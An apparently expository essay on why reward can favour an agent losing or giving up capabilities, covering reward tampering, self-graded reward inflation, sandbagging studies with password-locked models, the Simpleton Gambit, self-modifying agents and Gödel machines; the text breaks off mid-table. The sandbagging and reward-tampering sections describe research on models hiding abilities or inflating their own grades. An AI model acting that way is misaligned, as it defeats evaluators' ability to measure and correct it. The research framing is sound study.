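Function tampering and wireheading are possible only if the agent is part of the world it acts on, so that its actions can affect its own hardware and code. An agent that deletes its own planner needs the same kind of access, but it changes the part that chooses actions and leaves the sensors, the reward function and the reward signal alone. The warehouse robot's reward still accurately reflects the items it fetches and the penalties it incurs.

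Neither tampering nor capability loss requires an agent that aims at reward. In both cases, though, the policy has to try the behaviour before training can strengthen it.

Capability loss and reward tampering call for different remedies. One proposal against tampering is to have the agent judge every plan by its present reward function, including plans that would change that function. A commenter on *Clarifying wireheading terminology* gives the example of a cleaning robot that wants less trash lying around. It would not destroy its own camera, because it can predict that more trash would then stay on the floor. This safeguard would not protect the warehouse robot's planner, because deletion is worth 7.66 and idling 7.48 under the robot's present reward function, and both figures are correct.

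An agent that tampers with its reward may even have a stronger reason to stay capable. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an idealised agent that receives a large reward whenever people are satisfied with the world. No observation can rule out that the sending of the reward is itself what satisfies them, so the agent has an incentive to take control of the sending. *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a University of Oxford page about this research, gives the example of an agent that is rewarded for seeing a smile and glues a photograph of a smiling person to its camera. The page compares the agent to a heroin addict, but sees no reason to expect cognitive impairment. The agent would still choose actions effectively to stop anyone from removing the photograph.

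That agent needs its planner because people might interfere. If nobody could, it would not need one. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) analyses a case in which one tampering action is always available and always gives the maximum reward of 1, while honest work gives at most some lower amount r at each step. An agent that does honest work for one step loses at least 1 − r, even if it tampers at every later step. The best policy is therefore to tamper at every step, and a table with a single entry can do that. A planner would then use resources without increasing reward, so an agent that could delete it would gain by doing so.

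Africa and Ting also ran an experiment that shows how easily one can confuse tampering with lost ability. They trained two small language models, and in one condition they rewarded each model with the grade it gave its own answer. When Llama-3.1-8B summarised news articles in this condition, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was only about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under outside grading. But these figures measure performance, and a model that has learned to write anything and award itself full marks may still be able to summarise. One would have to restore honest grading to find out. The other model, Mistral-7B, inflated its grades in arithmetic while still getting about 75 per cent of the answers right.

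### Hidden, forgotten and damaged abilities

A model can also perform poorly while its ability is intact. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) defines sandbagging as strategic underperformance during evaluation by a model that has the capability and could show it in other contexts. Researchers often study sandbagging by deliberately building it into models. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to use certain abilities only if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model.

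A few good demonstrations were often enough to bring back the whole ability without the password. They also brought back other abilities, including some behind different passwords, which suggests that the models had kept these abilities all along rather than learning them afresh from the demonstrations.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) found stronger evidence of this in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. They changed the internal activity of eleven password-locked models along a single direction, using honest behaviour as a reference. This recovered 94 to 101 per cent of the gap between sandbagged and honest scores. A direction derived from grade-school science questions also recovered knowledge about hazardous subjects. Those questions could hardly have taught the models that knowledge, so the models must still have had it. Recovery was similar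 in models that had learned to sandbag through reinforcement learning. A reward for low scores can therefore teach a model to hide an ability without removing it.

These results suggest a rough test for engineers. If a few examples or a small internal adjustment restore an ability almost completely, the agent had only hidden it or stopped using it. If restoring the ability takes as much training as building it did, the agent had probably lost it. The test is less reliable for confirming a loss, because failing to restore an ability doesn't prove that it is gone. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that further training may fail to reveal a hidden ability if no good demonstrations exist, for instance because the model is better at the task than any human demonstrator.

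Catastrophic forgetting, in which a network overwrites an old skill while learning a new task, is a real loss, but it counts as rewarded capability loss only if keeping the old skill would have lowered the network's reward on the new task. Otherwise the forgetting is a side effect of learning the new task.

Accidental self-damage reduces both capability and reward, so reward can teach an agent to avoid it. In Gallego's version of the whisky environment, the detour around the whisky earns 44 points and the path through it usually earns about 1. Language models that reviewed only their visible reward after each round of attempts soon learned to take the detour. The same feedback would teach the warehouse robot to delete its planner, because the deletion increases its reward.

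### Hard cases

The table applies these distinctions to nine cases. "Task reward" means the reward the agent actually receives, or its score if the task is a test.

| Case | Does task reward rise? | Does the designer's purpose suffer? | Does capability fall? | Can it be recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot deletes its planner; owner wants only items | Yes | No | Yes | By reinstalling or retraining |
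| Robot deletes its planner; owner also wants other work | Yes | Yes | Yes | By reinstalling or retraining |
| Boat circles to collect bonuses | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Usually nothing to recover |
| Model inflates its own grades | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear without honest grading |
| Model sandbags on a test | No | Yes | No | Almost fully, in the models Le and colleagues tested |
| Agent drinks the whisky | No | Yes | Yes | When the environment resets |
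| Robot overwrites its planner with 50 new routes | Yes | Depends on the owner | Yes | By reinstalling or retraining |
| Robot deletes its planner and gets routes from a server | Yes | Only if the connection fails | Only for the robot alone | By copying the server's planner |
| Owner pays the robot to delete its planner | Yes | No | Yes | By reinstalling or retraining |

The robot that overwrites its planner with stored routes is a case of both forgetting and rewarded capability loss. Its memory is full, so it had to give something up to earn the reward from the new routes. If it had spare memory and overwrote the planner anyway, it would still lose the planner, but reward would not explain the loss.

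Whether the robot that relies on a server has lost the ability to plan depends on whether the server counts as part of the agent. The robot and server together can still plan, and may do so more efficiently than before, but the robot cannot plan alone. If the connection fails when the shelves are moved, it can navigate only the old layout. A judgement about capability must therefore specify which equipment the agent can rely on.

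A model that inflates its grades might only be tampering at first and lose capability later. Early on, it can still summarise well, but its reward doesn't depend on doing so. If training continues for long enough, and the parameters that support good summaries are useful for something else, the ability may fade. Two models with the same reward and accuracy could be at different stages, and only the one that can still summarise well would recover quickly once someone restored honest grading.

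The owner might reward deletion because warehouse workers feel safer around a robot that always takes the same aisle. The loss is then what the owner wanted, so the robot has not hacked its reward, tampered with it or made a mistake. But the reward for deletion depends on what the robot is, while the rest of its reward depends on what it fetches and the cost of fetching it.

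## Rewards for what an agent is: the Simpleton Gambit and deliberate irrationality

Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, describe a thought experiment called the Simpleton Gambit. An agent can get a very high reward by turning itself into a simpleton, which takes the same default action at every later step. LessWrong's reference entry, *Simpleton Gambit*, specifies that the reward is larger than the agent could get by doing anything else. An agent that accepts loses both its planner and its ability to respond to anything.

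Nobody could make this offer in the usual model of reinforcement learning, because the agent's program is outside the environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts an agent outside its environment with one inside it. Alexei is playing a video game, which he can treat as a function that turns his inputs into a score. Emmy is playing real life, so she, her actions and the program that chooses them are all part of the environment she is trying to optimise.

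Orseau and Ring moved their agent from Alexei's position one step towards Emmy's. The agent can rewrite its own code, which the environment can read but not change. The reward can therefore depend on which program the agent is running as well as on what it does.

Orseau described a more radical version in an interview by Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. The problem is to find the initial setting of the bits in a block of memory, on some computer or robot, that leads to the best future by some measure of utility. Orseau and Ring presented this framework as a measure of intelligence for agents that their environment computes and can modify. The possible settings include what Orseau calls stones, programs that ignore their inputs and always output the same value. A simpleton is a stone, and if the world rewards stones enough, a stone is the best program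 to put in the memory block.

### How an agent evaluates the offer

An ordinary planner assumes that it will take the best available action at each later step. A self-modifying agent can't assume this, because its successor may choose differently. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a companion paper that also lets the environment rewrite the agent's code, define the value of an action a after a history h as

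v(h, a) = Σ ρ(o | h, a) × [w × u(h′) + v(h′, c(h′))]

The sum is over every observation o that might follow, and ρ is the probability the agent assigns to o. The history h′ includes the new action and observation, u is the utility of that history, and w is the weight of that step. In the last term, c(h′) is the action that the agent's program at that point will take. If the agent has become a simpleton, this is always the default action.

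Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the agent discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, and that it earns 0.6 per step on average. Refusing the gambit is then worth 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. If the agent accepts, it still earns 0.6 on the current step and then gets 1 at every later step, which is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6. The formula correctly predicts that the simpleton will never make another choice, but this doesn't lower its return, because it gets the maximum reward whatever it does.

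### Which agents accept

Reward tempts only an agent that values reward. Ring and Orseau define four agents that share a basic formula and differ only in what they count as utility and how they weight future steps. The paper also describes a survival agent. Each agent's definition determines what an environment would have to offer to tempt it.

| Agent | What it maximises | What could make it become a simpleton |
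|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward over a fixed number of future steps | More reward |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching its goal once, preferably soon | Reaching the goal sooner or more reliably |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its own inputs | Inputs that are easier to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it will have learned by a later step | More new information than it could find by acting |
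| Survival | Keeping its original code | Nothing |

The reinforcement-learning agent accepts if it believes the offer and expects less than the maximum reward from refusing. This follows almost directly from the definition of the gambit.

According to Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Orseau and Ring concluded that under pressure from the environment, the goal-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents will also modify their code to maximise their utility, but the survival agent will not.

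For the goal-seeking agent, each step of delay halves the value of success. If it is sure to reach its goal on its own in three steps, that is worth 1/8. A genuine offer to satisfy the goal on the next step is worth 1/2, so the agent should accept if it thinks the offer has more than a one in four chance of being genuine. It can reach the goal only once, so it loses nothing by being a simpleton afterwards.

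The knowledge-seeking agent is harder to tempt. Orseau told Muehlhauser that an agent cannot fake knowledge by manipulating its environment, because it already knows whatever it puts there. This agent also sees no value in a trap where every observation is the same whatever it does, so an environment would have to offer it real information. The 2011 version, however, could mistake noise for information and might watch a detuned television forever, so an environment could perhaps have tempted it with static. Orseau said that a later design, developed with Lattimore and Hutter, did not have this defect.

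The prediction-seeking agent usually has little to gain. Ring and Orseau note that a good predictor makes only a limited number of mistakes, roughly the logarithm of one divided by the probability it first assigned to the true environment. If that probability is 1 in 1,024, the agent makes about ten mistakes over its whole existence. A perfectly predictable future could at most spare it those it has not yet made.

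The reinforcement-learning agent accepts the gambit, but a small change to the environment can make it protect its code instead. In another case that Ring and Orseau analyse, the agent has a device that lets it set its own reward to 1, and the only other program it could become is a simpleton that sets the reward to 0. The agent gets the maximum reward exactly as long as it keeps its original code, so, like the survival agent, it does best by protecting that code.

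Keeping the original code doesn't guarantee capability either. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent considers deletion likely enough, it never tries the action again, even if the action has become harmless. Its code is intact, but it has stopped exploring and may never learn something it needs to survive.

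### Accepting a false offer

LessWrong's entry adds a case in which the agent wrongly believes it is facing the gambit. The agent accepts, does not receive the reward, and does very badly because it can no longer take useful actions.

If the default action earns 0.1 per step in the numerical example, accepting a false offer is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5. An agent that gives the offer a probability p of being real should then accept if

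9.6p + 1.5(1 − p) > 6

which holds when p is above about 56 per cent. At 60 per cent confidence, accepting is the better bet, yet four in every ten such agents would ruin themselves.

An agent can usually learn from its mistakes, but a simpleton can't use what it learns, so it is worth checking the offer before accepting. Suppose the agent could find out for certain by waiting one step, and the offer would still be open. Waiting is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × [9.6p + 6(1 − p)], or 6 + 3.24p, so the agent should accept at once only if it is more than about 93 per cent confident. If the offer expires immediately, the agent can't check it and the threshold falls back to 56 per cent, which is one reason to be suspicious of such offers.

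### Three ways to value a changed future

Would an agent refuse if it understood the consequences better, or cared about them in the right way? Everitt and colleagues, in their 2016 paper on self-modification, distinguish three value functions for agents that can change themselves. In simplified notation, the value Q of an action is:

Hedonistic: Q = E[uₜ₊₁ + γV(π)]

Ignorant: Q = E[uₜ + γVₜ(π)]

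Realistic: Q = E[uₜ + γVₜ(πₜ₊₁)]

E stands for expected value, u for a utility function, and V for the value of everything after the current step. A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but predicts the future as if its present policy π would keep choosing its actions, even if it has modified itself. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts its actions from the policy it will actually have, πₜ₊₁.

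Their main example is a chess-playing agent that submits its moves as text. A bug in the interface also lets it submit a command that makes its utility function assign 1 to every outcome. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step by playing well, and a successor satisfied with any result would play carelessly and earn 0.1 on the original scale. The table compares this bug with the Simpleton Gambit, assuming the agent believes the offer.

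| Value function | Leave the bug alone | Use the bug | Refuse the gambit | Accept the gambit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | 6 | 9.6 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9.6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | 6 | 9.6 |

The hedonistic agent uses the bug because it expects to be satisfied. Yampolskiy recounts a similar case from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries by changing its own heuristics and goals. Lenat would leave it running overnight and often find it inactive in the morning. Eurisko had changed its rules so that making no errors counted as much as making productive discoveries, so it could succeed by doing nothing.

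The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may make the change by accident. The realistic agent still cares about winning at chess and foresees that its successor would lose, so it leaves the bug alone.

All three agents accept the gambit. Foresight doesn't lead the realistic agent to refuse, because it foresees a long series of maximum rewards. Judging by its present utility function doesn't either, because that function counts those rewards in full.

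### The theorem and its assumption

Everitt and colleagues proved that realistic agents make only safe modifications. If the agent's first policy is optimal under the realistic value function, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally according to the agent's original utility function, whatever the agent observes.

The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent could install a successor that would act badly after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, so this successor has lower expected utility than the current policy, and an agent that chooses optimally will not install it. The successor it does install also acts optimally, so the same reasoning applies at the next step.

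This comparison requires that the two options differ only in the successor's later choices. Modification-independence guarantees this, because neither the agent's utility function nor its beliefs about its next observation then depend on the record of self-modifications. Everitt and colleagues call the condition on beliefs mainly technical, and consider it reasonable if the agent's internals are secure enough that changes to them can't affect its observations.

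The gambit violates this condition. An agent might make the same chess move either while staying as it is or while becoming a simpleton. With the self-modifications deleted, the two histories are identical, so a modification-independent belief has to predict the same next reward for both. But in the gambit the reward is 1 in one case and 0.6 on average in the other, so the theorem's model cannot represent the offer. Only the belief about the reward has to change, because a reinforcement-learning agent's utility is still the latest reward and can stay modification-independent.

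Everitt and colleagues note that Orseau and Ring had already discussed a value function equivalent to the realistic one. The gambit and the theorem therefore concern the same kind of agent, and their conclusions differ because only in the gambit can the environment respond to the agent's code.

The theorem also protects capability only weakly, even where its assumption holds. "Safe" means that a successor must do as well as the original when judged by the original utility function. Such a successor could be a huge table of correct responses that cannot take on a different task. It may also act badly after moves that the agent would never make.

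Everitt and colleagues mention two losses that a realistic agent may want. Some designs let an agent's utility function change as it learns what people value. A realistic agent that judges these changes by its initial function will want to become one that no longer learns, so that its initial goals stay in force. Other designs make an agent occasionally try actions that seem inferior, so that it doesn't get stuck with a false picture of the world. This usually lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may remove its own tendency to explore. Neither case requires an environment that can read code. The two cases don't contradict the theorem, because an agent that deliberately explores, or whose goals drift, did not start with a policy that was optimal by its initial utility function.

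In some versions of the gambit, a realistic agent refuses. In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch calls the gambit a Faustian deal and works through a version in which accepting also replaces the agent's utility function with one that is always at its maximum. An agent that adds up the utility it will experience at each step accepts if its immediate loss is smaller than the later gain from permanent satisfaction. Heinisch compares it to people who choose bliss over the power to shape their future, especially when their opportunities are poor anyway. An agent that judges everything by its final utility function always accepts. A commenter proposed another agent that refuses the deal. It knows that a different utility function will choose its later actions, but it judges the results by its current one.

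The agent refuses because being satisfied by a new standard would do nothing for its present goals, just as the chess agent gains nothing from calling every game a win. Foresight and stable goals therefore protect a capability against a bribe that works by changing the agent's goals, but not against one that offers something the agent already wants.

### Schelling's advantage and Parfit's robber

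People can also gain by becoming less rational. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that the ability to reason clearly can be a handicap in a conflict. A threat works only if its target can understand it, compare the consequences and give in. There is little point in threatening someone who visibly can't do one of these things, so a person can have good reason to want to be less rational or to have fewer options.

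The philosopher Derek Parfit turned this into a story in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). An armed robber breaks into a house and threatens to shoot the owner's children one by one unless the owner opens a safe full of gold. The police are 15 minutes away. If the owner opens the safe, the robber may kill the whole family anyway, because they could identify his car. If the owner refuses, the robber may kill a child to show that he is serious. The owner drinks a drug that causes a short period of complete irrationality, then tells the robber to go ahead and shoot, and asks for more when tortured. No threat can now get the safe open, so the robber has nothing to gain by staying, and the owner seems unlikely to note down his number plate.

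Parfit's story has no numbers, but invented ones show how it works. Suppose the family's survival is worth 100 to the owner, the gold is worth 10, and nothing has any value if the family dies.

| What the owner does | Chance the family survives | Gold kept? | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the safe | 50% | No | 50 |
| Refuses with a clear head | 40% | Yes | 44 |
| Takes the drug | 90% | Yes | 99 |
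| Pretends to be mad, and the robber believes it | 95% | Yes | 104.5 |
| Pretends to be mad, and the robber doesn't believe it | 40% | Yes | 44 |

The drug is the best option that doesn't depend on the owner's acting ability. Its remaining 10 per cent risk accounts for harm the owner might do while irrational. Pretending is slightly safer if the robber believes it, because the owner can still look after the children. On these figures, though, it beats the drug only if the robber is at least 91 per cent likely to believe it, so the case for actually becoming irrational is stronger when irrationality is harder to fake.

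Parfit concluded that it can be rational to make oneself irrational for a time, but that what one then does is still irrational. The philosopher David Gauthier held that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. They disagree about whether the owner's behaviour under the drug was rational, but on both views taking the drug was the right decision.

The story differs from a lasting capability loss because the drug soon wears off. Its effect needs to last only until the robber gives up or the police arrive, and an owner who stayed irrational would be worse off the next morning. A permanent loss would make sense only for someone who faced such threats all the time, or whose opponents could wait for the drug to wear off.

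A more limited commitment can also protect against threats. If the safe had a time lock that nobody could override, and the robber knew it, threats could not make the owner open it. The owner would lose one option but keep the ability to reason. However, the time lock would not address the robber's wish to get rid of witnesses, as the drug does in Parfit's story.

A warehouse robot could be in a similar position, even with no robbers involved. If it can plan a way round obstacles, workers may learn that they can leave their trolleys in its aisle and it will take the long way round, whereas if they know it can only follow the aisle, they have a reason to keep the aisle clear. The robot might earn more reward without its planner, even though the planner always finds the best route round a trolley, because the planner's skill makes it convenient to block the aisle. Here too, a reliable rule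 never to leave the aisle would be enough, if the workers could see that the robot was bound by it.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, apply this kind of reasoning to goals, arguing that an artificial general intelligence might change its utility function to become better at cooperating, bargaining, promising, threatening, and resisting or engaging in blackmail. This works only if others can at least partly observe the utility function and treat the system differently because of it. Modification-independence rules out these gains as well as the gambit.

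### Are these problems unfair?

One objection from decision theory to examples like the gambit is that, for any method of making decisions, one can invent a problem that punishes agents for using it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) illustrates this with an agent that always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet. If someone gives a fortune to agents that decide this way, the agent gets rich, but that is no reason to think it decides well. On this view, a problem is fair only if the payoff depends on what the agent does or would do, not on how it arrives at its choices.

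The words "or would do" matter because of Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor offers an agent two boxes. One contains a thousand pounds, and the other contains a million only if the predictor expects the agent to leave the thousand behind. The problem is fair by the definition above, because every agent that would leave the thousand gets the million, whatever reasoning leads it to that choice. Some philosophers nevertheless consider it unfair to anyone who takes both boxes.

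Whether the gambit is fair depends on what earns the reward. If the environment rewards every agent that will always take the default action, an agent with a planner can qualify by never using it to choose anything else. The problem is then fair, and the agent doesn't need to lose the planner. It may still have trouble qualifying if the whole reward comes at the start, because it would later have a reason to go back to choosing. If the environment checks the program and rewards only a simpleton's code, two agents with identical behaviour get different rewards. That is unfair by the definition, and an agent that keeps an idle planner no longer qualifies.

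Even then, the objection doesn't fully apply to the gambit. The alphabetical agent gets its fortune for having been built a certain way, and other agents can't decide how they were built. But an agent that can rewrite its code can decide to become a simpleton, just as Parfit's owner can decide to take the drug. Considered as a single decision, the gambit is as fair as an offer of money for a kidney, because the agent can accept or refuse, with different consequences, and any agent that accepts gets the same reward.

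An unfair reward is a poor measure of how well an agent reasons. A simpleton that earns 1 per step isn't wiser than the planner it replaced. It would also be a mistake to redesign a good decision method just because someone could invent a problem that punishes agents for using it. But reward can still favour capability loss, because a process that ranks agents by expected reward will rank the simpleton higher and has no step that discards unfair rewards.

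The definition of unfairness doesn't show that such tasks are rare, either. *Creating Environments to Design and Test Embedded Agents*, a proposal for software worlds in which to compare agents, observes that some of the hardest decisions in life are hard because other people are predicting us. It therefore proposes including a reliable predictor that the agents can't interfere with, for example by giving the predictor ten turns for each of theirs. People often base predictions on what an agent is like as well as on what it has done.

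Someone who cares only about behaviour may still reward an agent for having simple machinery. A warehouse owner who wants a guarantee that a robot will never enter the loading bay can check 50 stored routes in an afternoon. Checking every route that a planner might produce is much harder. If the owner allows only robots that pass the check to work near people, a robot with a planner loses that work, even if it would never have entered the loading bay. The owner would happily use a planner that was as easy to check.

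A designer can even reward the end of agency by accident. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) formally defined death for AIXI, an idealised agent that can learn any computable environment, and found that rescaling the rewards can turn it from suicidal to self-preserving. A dead agent receives nothing more, which is equivalent to a reward of 0 per step. If the agent expects −0.2 per step while alive, it does better by dying. If the designer adds 1 to every reward, it expects 0.8 per step and has a reason to stay alive. In a task that goes on forever whatever the agent does, adding the same constant to every reward would not change the best policy.

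Rewards for losing a capability are not necessarily more common than rewards for keeping one. For every imaginable environment that rewards an agent for becoming a simpleton, there is another that rewards it for staying capable, and an employer who wants a flexible robot may well check that it has a planner. The gambit in its pure form would also need someone willing to give the maximum reward forever in return for nothing useful, which would be very unusual. An agent's code can affect its reward in more ordinary ways, though, even if nobody reads it. Timed chess is an unfair problem by the strict definition, because two players can choose exactly the same moves and get different results if one takes longer to find them.

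## The cost of thinking and the program that could delete its own search

A chess player with one minute left on the clock can lose from a winning position by looking too long for the best move. Planning takes time, memory and power, so an agent that is short of these has to decide how much to think as well as what to do. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts a driver who must react at once to a sudden obstacle with someone choosing a retirement investment, who has time to deliberate.

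### The value of a computation

In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) proposed that a program should treat each step of its search as a decision, like a move in the world. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the program's choice minus the cost of computing. The program should keep carrying out the most valuable computation until none has a positive value, then stop thinking and act.

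A computation can improve a choice only by changing it. Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, writes the expected benefit of examining a rival to the best move found so far as

∫ p(x)(x − α) dx, over all x greater than α

Here α is the value of the current best move, and p(x) is the probability density of the rival move's estimated value after the computation. Values of x below α add nothing, because the program would then keep its current best move.

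*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with three actions. Action A is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and action B is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. The third action has a known value, so one can think of it as a stored response. The agent can find out exactly what A or B is worth, losing 0.2 for each one it checks.

Suppose the stored response is worth 1.2. B is worth only 1 on average, so an agent that didn't think would use the stored response. If it checks B, it has a 50 per cent chance of finding that B is worth 1.75, which is 0.55 more than the stored response. The expected improvement is 0.275, and after the cost of 0.2 the computation is worth 0.075, so the agent should check. If B turns out badly, checking A offers a 50 per cent chance of gaining 0.3. The expected gain of 0.15 is less than the cost of checking, so the agent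 should stop and use the stored response.

If the stored response is worth 1.6 instead, checking B improves the expected result by only 0.075 and checking A can't improve it at all, so the agent should act without thinking. The same is true whenever the stored response is worth more than 1.35.

Russell and Wefald's method evaluates each computation as if it were the last, though they showed that this assumption doesn't hold in general. An agent that judges its planner this way may undervalue it and stop computing too early. For example, if the stored response is worth 0, checking B looks useless, because the agent would choose B whatever the check showed. But if B turns out to be worth 0.25, checking A becomes worthwhile too, and that possibility makes checking B worth 0.0125 more than it costs. The definition in *Learning to select computations* (2017) avoids this mistake by assuming that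 the agent will continue to compute optimally and subtracting the cost of the whole sequence.

Even a rough version of the method can save a great deal of search. Russell tested a program for the board game Othello against a standard search that evaluated positions in the same way. In an eight-game match against a version that looked six moves ahead, Russell's program won six games and examined about 76,000 positions, roughly one-sixtieth of the 4.6 million its opponent examined. Eight games are too few to show that it played better, and the position counts leave out the time it spent deciding which positions to examine.

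Hay and colleagues also proved that an ideal agent performs, on average, at most as many computations as the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. With a stored response worth 1.6, knowing everything about A and B would improve the agent's choice by 0.075 on average, so the limit is 0.075 / 0.2 = 0.375 computations. If the stored response is certain to be the best action, perfect information has no value and the limit is zero. For example, a robot that knows the best route through a warehouse that never changes should not run its planner again.

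This reasoning supports leaving the robot's planner off, but not deleting it. Deciding whether the robot should have a planner at all requires comparing whole programs.

### The best program for a given machine

Deciding what to think about takes time too, and can be harder than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, therefore don't ask for the best action, or for the best sequence of computations before an action. They ask for the best program that a given machine can run:

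l* = the program l that maximises V(l, M, E)

An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that can run on its machine M would achieve a higher V than its program l, where V is the average utility of running l on M across a set of environments E, each with its own probability. For example, a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of chess programs, and at least one of them must have the highest expected score under tournament rules. A program that always finds the perfect move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long would not score highest.

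The definition doesn't require a planner. Russell and Subramanian judge an agent by what it does, not by what it thinks "or even whether it thinks at all". Their simplest agents consist of decision procedures, each with a running time and a quality, the expected reward from following its advice. The agent runs them in a fixed order and, when time is up, follows the best advice it has.

Suppose a stored rule takes one second and has a quality of 0.5, while a planner takes six seconds and has a quality of 0.9. The best program then depends on the deadline:

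| Deadline | Rule alone | Planner alone | Rule, then planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 seconds | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Any time up to 10 seconds, equally likely | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.57 |

Russell and Subramanian proved that if the deadline is known, no program does better than the best single procedure that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but every second lowers the score by the same amount, the best program is the procedure with the highest quality after that deduction. With a deduction of 0.1 per second, the rule scores 0.4 and the planner 0.3, so the best program is the rule alone. With a deduction of 0.05 per second, the planner is better, scoring 0.6 to the rule's 0.45.

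Russell and Subramanian studied uncertain deadlines in a simulated mail-sorting centre, where a letter could arrive before the machine had read the previous one. They compared a sequence of neural networks with the best single network. At about six letters a minute, the sequence did about 7 per cent better, and its advantage grew as arrival times became more variable. They concluded that an agent facing unexpected demands should have several default behaviours, from simple to sophisticated.

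With a five-second deadline, the rule alone earns no more than the rule followed by a planner that never finishes. But the planner takes up some of the machine's fixed memory. If that memory could instead hold a better rule, with a quality of 0.6, every optimal program for this deadline would leave the planner out.

The result also depends on which environments the designer chooses, just as the warehouse robot's best option depended on how often the shelves moved. If the agent learns and its program is too small, Russell and Subramanian expect that the program may never settle on one best form. It would have to look less far ahead and rewrite itself as it became obsolete.

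### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that can rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the change is useful. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed formulas that refer to themselves.

The machine has a single life of T steps. At any time t, its utility is the expected sum of the rewards it has still to receive:

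u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)]

There is no discount factor, so a reward at the last step counts as much as one now. Only the machine's remaining lifetime limits the value of the future.

The initial software has two main parts. The solver deals with the environment, and may be any ordinary learning algorithm. The proof searcher runs alongside it and looks for useful changes to the software. It reasons from axioms, which are statements that it takes as true without proof:

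- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory.
- Reward axioms give the cost of each instruction and the reward for each relevant input.
- Environment axioms describe what the machine's designers know about how the world responds to its outputs.
- Initial-state axioms describe the machine's own starting software.
- Utility axioms state what the machine is supposed to maximise.

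The machine can contain a full description of itself without paradox, since an ordinary program can print its own code. Under the reward axioms, running instructions lowers the reward, so the machine can gain simply by running less software. Modification-independence excludes this possibility.

The proof searcher tries out short programs that generate proofs. It gives each one running time in proportion to an initial estimate of how promising it is, and doubles the total time in each round. Each candidate consists of a rewriting program and a proof about that program. The machine runs the rewriting program only if the proof ends with a statement of this form:

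u(switch at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁)

The time t₁ is slightly in the future because the machine needs time to check the statement before acting on it. The rewriting program may then replace the solver, the axioms, the utility function or the proof searcher itself.

### Why the proof counts what search could still find

A machine that accepted every improvement might install a slightly better solver, delete its proof searcher to save time, and miss a much better solver that it would have found later. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem rules this out if the axioms are consistent. A machine that doesn't switch keeps searching, so the utility of not switching already includes every better rewrite that it would find later. Before it switches, the machine must therefore prove that it gains more by switching now than by waiting. Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la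 Gödel*, says that the proof must have demonstrated "the uselessness of continuing the proof search" for better rewrites.

The comparison therefore includes the option value of keeping the proof searcher. Suppose a machine's present routine earns 1 per step if it has the processor to itself, but 0.8 while the proof searcher is running. The axioms imply that another 100 steps of search will find a routine that earns 1.5 per step, and that further search will find nothing better. If the machine has 1,000 steps left, deleting the searcher now earns 1,000. Searching for 100 steps and then using the new routine earns 0.8 × 100 + 1.5 × 900 = 1,430. Because deleting the searcher now would earn less, the machine cannot prove that it should do so.

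The machine doesn't need to calculate both utilities exactly, only to prove which is higher. For example, if a change makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast and takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime to install, it may be easy to prove that the change is worthwhile without knowing how much utility it will add.

Schmidhuber expects that the machine will often keep some proof search. It may speed up parts of the searcher, change the order in which the searcher generates proofs, or adjust the searcher's share of processor time. He also suggests that small rewrites will often be easier to justify than total ones. For example, an agent with an empty fridge, half an hour before the shops close, can prove that it should set off now and work out the exact route later.

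But Schmidhuber also says that in some "uninteresting environments reward is maximized by becoming dumb". If the task is to repeat one rewarding action forever, as quickly as possible, the machine may delete most of its slower software, including the proof searcher. In a related example, repeatedly pressing a lever earns the most reward, but the initial solver starts with a long set-up phase that earns none. With simple enough axioms, there is a short proof that the machine should interrupt the set-up and start pressing the lever.

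### A short life and a long one

Whether the machine should delete its searcher can depend on how long the machine has left to run. Suppose it could also pause the searcher, but storing it reduces reward by 0.01 per step. The table gives the expected total reward for different lifetimes.

| Steps left | Delete the searcher now | Pause it for good | Search for 100 steps, then use the new routine |
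|---|---|---|---|
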